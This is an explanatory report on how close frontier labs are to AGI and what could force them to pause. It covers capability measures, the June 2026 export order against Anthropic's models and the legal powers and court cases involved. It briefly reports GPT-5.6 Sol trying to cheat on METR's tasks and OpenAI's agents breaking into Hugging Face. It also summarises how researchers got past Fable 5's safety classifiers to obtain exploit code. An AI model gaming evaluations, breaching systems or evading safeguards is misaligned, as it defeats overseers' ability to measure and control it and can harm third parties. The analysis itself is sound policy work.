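# How close a frontier lab can get to AGI before it is forced to pause, and what would force it

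## What counts as an involuntary pause, and how nearness to AGI is measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several frontier labs have said they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Parts of that work stopped temporarily in 2026. A US export-control order took Anthropic's two strongest models offline in June, OpenAI stopped training some of its models more than once between July and October, and Anthropic delayed a training run.

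How close a frontier lab can get to AGI before it is forced to pause has no single answer, because most of the terms are loosely defined. A "pause" may halt the training of new models or only the sale of finished ones. "Forced" may mean ordered by a court, or it may include pressure on the lab after an accident. A model that counts as AGI under one current definition can fall well short under another. Depending on the definitions used, either a frontier lab has already been forced to pause close to AGI, or no lab has been forced to pause and none has been close.

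### What can stop, and what carries on

A frontier model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which it learns from a very large body of data. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff use the model, often for AI research. Release to customers, if it happens, is the last stage. A lab can have different models at different stages at the same time, pretraining one while its researchers use another and customers pay for a third.

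A stop at one stage can therefore leave the others running. An order against releasing a model may still let the lab's researchers use it to build the next one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. A ban on new pretraining would likewise allow RL training and internal use to continue. Even during a halt to all training, researchers and their AI agents could prepare the next run, so the halt may delay the lab by less than its full length.

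Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders see least and the one that matters most to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

### Who decides

An imposed pause is one the lab cannot lawfully or physically refuse, because of a government order, a court injunction, a cut in chip supply, or sabotage. The export-control order of June 2026 is the clearest example. A pressured pause is one the lab chooses after an incident or under threat of outside action. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A precautionary pause is one the lab chooses without an incident or threat. Anthropic's delayed training run is the nearest case from 2026.

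Defining an involuntary pause as one imposed on the lab is strictly correct but too narrow to be of much use, since a lab that stops on Monday because it expects an order on Friday has hardly made a free choice. Counting every pause made under pressure as involuntary is too broad, because it includes pauses the lab would have made anyway. Outsiders can rarely establish what the managers would have done without the pressure, but they can more easily find out who has the power to restart. After an order, the lab needs a court or an official to let it resume, while after a pause made under pressure it can resume when its own managers are satisfied.

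### Four meanings of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy, so a system that needs a person at every step does not qualify. It sets no cost limit and does not specify which humans the system must outperform.

Google DeepMind prefers to measure progress toward AGI in levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the scheme, which Morris and colleagues devised. The scheme sorts systems by breadth (narrow or general) and by depth, with six levels from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman AI, better than all humans). Level 1, "Emerging", requires only that a system match unskilled humans, as METR notes in a short survey of definitions. Level 4, "Virtuoso", requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled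 adults. Deep Blue, the chess computer, reached Level 4 as a narrow system, but no general system had done so when the paper appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a spring 2026 survey, sets a much more demanding standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

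The remaining approach is to test AI systems on a range of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the ten broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of psychological testing, to produce a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The total doesn't show how uneven GPT-5's abilities were, with ten points in each of two abilities and none in another. Google DeepMind has since moved some way towards this approach. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says the field lacks empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

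One system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. A model that answers every exam item as well as an educated adult when prompted, but loses track of any project within a day, would score 100% on the exam and fail OpenAI's charter because it lacks autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, finds this weakness in the test-based ones. They leave out autonomous agency and do not state whether prompted performance is enough. OpenAI could stretch the term AGI to an agent that beats people at most paid work but is mediocre at law and costs ten times a human salary to run. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard would exclude that agent for both its legal work and its cost. A system no better than an unskilled person at desk work already qualifies for a level of the ladder with "AGI" in its name, but falls far short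 of the other three definitions.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the AGI definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, where progress lags, but has no requirements for long projects or new scientific ideas. A model could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### The time horizon

Since no definition commands agreement, most discussion of nearness falls back on measurements. The best known is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced as a way to express a model's ability in human working time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six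 times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half at t = h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a probability of 0.8, and it is always shorter, often by a lot. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was about sixteen hours, and its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and the gap between the two horizons supports his objection.

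A model's time horizon is not how long it can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. Nor does it mean that the model can do every task up to that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software. METR (2026), a note by one of the method's originators on its limits, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

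The measurement becomes unreliable at the top of the range because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the point where its success rate falls to one half, and strong models fail too few of them. METR's (2026) January task suite has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more, and most of the longer ones have estimated rather than measured human completion times. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR (2026) also roughly estimated that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by around 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

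Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat on some of the tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not endorse any of the three as a robust measurement.

METR published a revision of its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The revision adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did badly on the tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff thought useful. The June order and OpenAI's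 pauses came between the May warning and this revision, so any horizon that METR gave at the time for the models involved comes from the suite with the 16-hour ceiling.

The differences between METR's tasks and real work weaken any inference from the hours on its chart to office jobs, but they matter much less when comparing two models on the same tasks. METR concedes that its tasks have automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with and little penalty for mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes too far in concluding from this that the chart shows almost nothing about the automation of real work. The long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, is firmer than any single value. But the chart cannot supply a threshold for AGI. METR's note on limits mentions a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which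 case no number of hours would count as reaching it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because, it explains, models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years, after which those benchmarks cannot separate a good model from a better one. The index combines 41 benchmarks and uses the results of models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. A model gets a higher value by doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI can therefore place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no useful benchmark in common.

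An ECI value is an abstract number, as Epoch AI says, and one has to convert it back into test scores to see what it means. GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, solved 8% of a set of very hard mathematics questions from FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, solved 19%, so about three points make a large difference on that test in that range. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that three points need not mean the same amount of ability higher up the scale, because no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. If he is right, the index can rank models, but claims about how much faster they are improving rest on a convention. The ECI also misses any abilities its benchmarks don't test, and no value on it corresponds to AGI.

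### The share of research that AI does

The remaining measure is how much of a lab's work of building AI is now done by AI. It comes closest to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, and it is the hardest to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the average success rate of its agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates differed greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

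These figures seem to conflict with METR's chart, where a model released in February had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He has a point about messy work, but part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its human testers start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would, and METR says that its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need. A task listed at 12 hours may take someone who knows the code much less time.

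The share of work that AI does is also different from the speed-up it brings. If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of the working hours, and people did the rest as slowly as before, the whole would go at most twice as fast, and checking the AI's output would reduce that gain. METR tried to measure the speed-up directly at Anthropic, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its conclusions. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that the use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the gain. One main piece of evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, so Lewis's doubt about the units applies here too.

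Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measurement matters to Anthropic because the company has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR has read her colleagues' report and thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already.

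## The US order that took Anthropic's two strongest models offline in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting out a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine the strongest AI models before their release. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. A draft had proposed 90 days, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing new models.

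Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence for two models that were already in use. It relied on export law. The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order did not affect export law, because the disclaimer covers only section 3.

### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything harmful.

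Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with US officials. Politico reported that the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the bypass. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays both accounts.

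The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Within hours the company switched off both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

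Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, after about 18 days offline.

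By then, Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the restriction to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, had asked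 on June 18 what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. Lutnick lifted it without announcing a test that another lab could use to get its own restriction lifted.

### How an export rule reached every customer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally sets controls by publishing a rule, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer.

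An is-informed letter avoids most of that procedure. BIS confidentially notifies one company in writing that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

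Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials said they feared such a diversion, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

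The order reached people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing the technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore counts as sending it to Canada, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

To obey without shutting down, Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of everyone using the two models. It did not ask for nationality at sign-up. Location is a poor substitute, because users can disguise it and a foreign national may be in an American office, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Many users also never log in to Anthropic's own service. A business may have connected the model to internal tools that pass on requests from any employee, or from automated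 agents acting for employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the compliance problem extended to these indirect uses.

Anthropic could legally apply for a licence, but until one arrived, each exchange with a foreign user exposed it to prosecution, and it had no way to exclude only those users. So Americans also lost access to the models under a rule about foreigners, even though Americans' use was not an export. The shutdown resulted as much from this practical difficulty as from the law. A lab that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter would have harmed it much less.

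### Doubts about the order's legality

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had extended controls to model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

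In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes weights, outputs and access as things that export law might control. He finds the weights the easiest case because they are the technology itself. However, customers send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive only an answer, never the weights. An answer might still count as technology if it supplied information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular outputs. Most of those outputs did not yet exist, and BIS does not regard potential access to technology as a release.

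The order therefore had to rest on access, its weakest ground. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that BIS did not clearly have this power already, but it does not prove that BIS lacked it, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt.

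Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a slow form of release. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison is good but does not settle the matter, because recovering source code is difficult and inefficient, whereas Anthropic says that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have already extracted abilities from its models by systematic querying. Even if distillation justifies some control on access, it would more naturally justify a limit on bulk use than a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

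The order also drew a procedural objection. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that an is-informed letter does not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that BIS seeks for a licence. His explanation covers the letter but not section 4817. The House members had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Lutnick could avoid that question by relying on section 744.22(b) alone, but that section concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and his order covered every foreign national. Neither section seems sufficient on its own, and it is doubtful that combining them would give him the authority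 he needed.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took these objections to court. The American company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in Washington to have the order struck down, and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim that it has a contractual right to use the model. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 is informational material, which sanctions law protects from such controls.

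Lutnick withdrew the order seven days after Legion filed, before the court had decided whether it was lawful. Legion then had the access it wanted, and there was nothing left for an injunction to stop. Federal courts ordinarily dismiss such a case as moot, though a plaintiff can argue that the government is likely to repeat the conduct. The suit thus did not end the pause, and it produced no ruling against Commerce's theory of access.

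### The government's reasons

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Forecast International reports that Semafor's source also cited a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had complained, and said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

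The best defence of the order holds even if the government was wrong about the bypass. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if officials thought that a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable point, because Anthropic can restore a model after two weeks, but nobody can take back an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service has already obtained.

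The evidence published so far favours Anthropic. The company says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. These are Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the results. The government has published no competing evaluation. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named that centre when lawmakers asked him who in the department assesses such risks.

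A bypass that gives an attacker only what a weaker public model already provides is a poor reason for a worldwide recall. Fear that the same method would unlock much more would have been a better reason, but nobody has publicly shown that the method did so. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities, and critics suspected that the order was connected to the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic.

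Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That conclusion follows, though it sounds self-serving, if every safeguard now in use has some narrow bypass, as the company also maintains. The trigger for the June order was a kind of flaw that one can expect to find in almost any frontier model, not a measured level of general ability or even a new level of cyber ability.

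### Access stopped and training did not

The licence requirement applied to the two finished models Lutnick named. It did not cover a successor still in training, and training a model is not in itself an export. Anthropic did not report a halt to any training run in either of its two statements, and it trained the new classifier during the suspension. The order also did not prevent staff who were American citizens or permanent residents from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their research.

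The order did cover Anthropic's other foreign staff. From June 12 to June 26, they could not use either model without a licence. The June 26 exemption restored their access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards, so researchers would have had little further need of it. The order therefore interrupted part of Anthropic's internal research for two weeks at most. How much work was lost depends on how many researchers held visas and how far they relied on the two models, and Anthropic has given no figure for either. Research is very unlikely to have stopped completely, because the older models were still running and colleagues could take over.

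Commerce could do more damage to research with a narrower order. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but would shut out foreign employees who work with the weights directly. He adds that this might bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. On the legal analysis above, such a control would also be easier to defend in court than an order that removes a product from the market.

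Even then, citizens and permanent residents could continue the training run. A long sales ban might still slow the lab by reducing the revenue that helps pay for computing power. Two models were offline for 18 days while the rest stayed on sale, which was too short a time to test this.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. The White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

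The first group had 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company said it had agreed because cooperation seemed the surest way to a broader release within weeks. It also reported that Sol had not crossed the Critical threshold for cyber risk in its own safety policy, so that policy had not required the delay.

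No official is known to have threatened OpenAI. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that declined to withdraw a model, so OpenAI made its decision under pressure. The restriction limited which customers could use models OpenAI had already built, and gave it no reason to stop training the next ones.

The executive order of June 2 had meanwhile given federal agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer might refuse to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the dangers. When lawmakers asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next lab come forward, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our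 disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. He was fairly candid that the voluntary scheme is backed by a threat, though the legality of the threatened order is doubtful.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead define the technical features that concern it and list them in a temporary control category, so that every developer would know in advance which models were affected. This would be much less arbitrary than a private letter, but it would still be a control on exports. The June 2 framework comes a little closer to covering training, because it lets a developer ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but it gives the government no power to stop that development.

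### Other powers a president might use against a training run

To halt training, a president would need authority over what a company does with its own computers. Among existing statutes, the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely to provide it. Section 101(a) lets the president require a company to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of its other work. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote national defence. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act's milder information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on very large training runs. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

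The best argument for using the act to stop a training run relies on the power to allocate facilities. A president could direct a lab's data centres to urgent defence work, such as finding and repairing flaws in government software, leaving too little capacity for training. Commerce's regulations under the act also allow an allocation directive to require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to move facilities from one use to another. A president might therefore try to order the stop directly, without assigning the chips other work.

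The main obstacle is the act's purpose, which is to supply the country's defence. Congress gave the president a way to decide who gets scarce resources first, and a ban on building a dangerous model doesn't allocate any. A court might well accept an order that took over computing capacity for a real defence project and reject one that left the same chips idle. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find under section 101(b) that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The original act also let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953, and most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. With a cooperative court, the act could delay a training run for as long as the defence work lasted,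 but it is a poor basis for an open-ended ban.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has the advantage of expressly allowing prohibitions. Once the president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he may block or prohibit transactions and the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Courts have often read those two words broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic have foreign investors, and frontier labs have foreign customers and suppliers. A president could therefore argue that the labs' models and data centres are property in which foreigners have an interest, and that a hostile state's attempts to steal or misuse a model are the required threat from abroad.

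This argument is better suited to stopping a transfer than a training run, because the statute requires a threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would qualify, but a Californian company losing control of its own model would not, or at least not obviously. A court would also be reluctant to conclude that Congress meant the act to cover every firm with a foreign shareholder, since the president could then regulate much of the domestic economy by declaring an emergency.

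Harvard Law Review finds this statute an even weaker alternative basis for the June order than export law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which helps the government's case. But Congress amended the act, through the Berman Amendment, to forbid controls on the import or export of informational materials, and a model and its answers may count as such. An existing emergency declaration on information technology, Executive Order 13873, fits no better, since President Trump designed it in 2019 to keep foreign adversaries' products out of American networks. The Berman objection would matter less if the government stopped a training run, because a company training a model on its own servers is not importing or exporting information. The government would still need a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property.

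Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains the most drastic wording. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, subsection (d) lets him close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment, or put it under the control of a government department. The act defines wire communication to include signals of all kinds sent by wire or cable, together with facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". In a data centre used for training, the chips continuously exchange signals over cables, and fibre connects the building to the outside world. On a literal reading, a president who had proclaimed a threat of war could order the data centre closed, which would end the training run.

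The wartime condition is a serious obstacle, since alarm about a powerful model alone would not meet it. But a president might point to a foreign state's cyberattacks, and judges tend to defer to presidents on questions of war, so the condition could be met. It would be harder to argue that a data centre is a communications facility. Congress was writing about telephone and telegraph networks, which carry messages between people. A lab moves signals between chips to compute, and if that were enough, the section would apply to any office with a computer network. The president could more plausibly use it to cut a data centre's outside cables. That would disconnect the lab's customers, but a training run whose data was already in the building could in principle continue.

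## What courts can stop

When Commerce sent its June letter, the administration had already lost a court ruling to Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Two courts examined the dispute in detail, and one lifted a restraint the government had placed on the company. Persuading a court to impose a restraint on a lab is much harder.

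### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it kept them because it believed that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

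On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have forced Anthropic to provide more rather than pause.

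Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3.

The designation was narrower than the announcement. Hegseth used two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41, which let the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. The Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude and bar contractors from using it in military work. Neither law gave Hegseth any power over what Anthropic trained or over its other sales.

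Hegseth's announcement threatened training more than the designation did. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the announcement required Amazon to choose between them, and a lab that loses its computing supplier cannot continue a training run. But the government backed away from that reading in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the Justice Department's concessions, including that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. The district court later held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

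### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. The same day it also sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because section 4713 has its own route of appeal. Seventeen days later Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Lin (2026) restored the situation as of February 27 but left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers by lawful means.

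Lin gave final judgment on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had violated due process by giving the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The Pentagon's own conduct contributed heavily to its defeat. On March 4, the day after the designation, its chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April, officials were discussing how agencies might use Anthropic's Mythos, even though the government was still calling the company a threat. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

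The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

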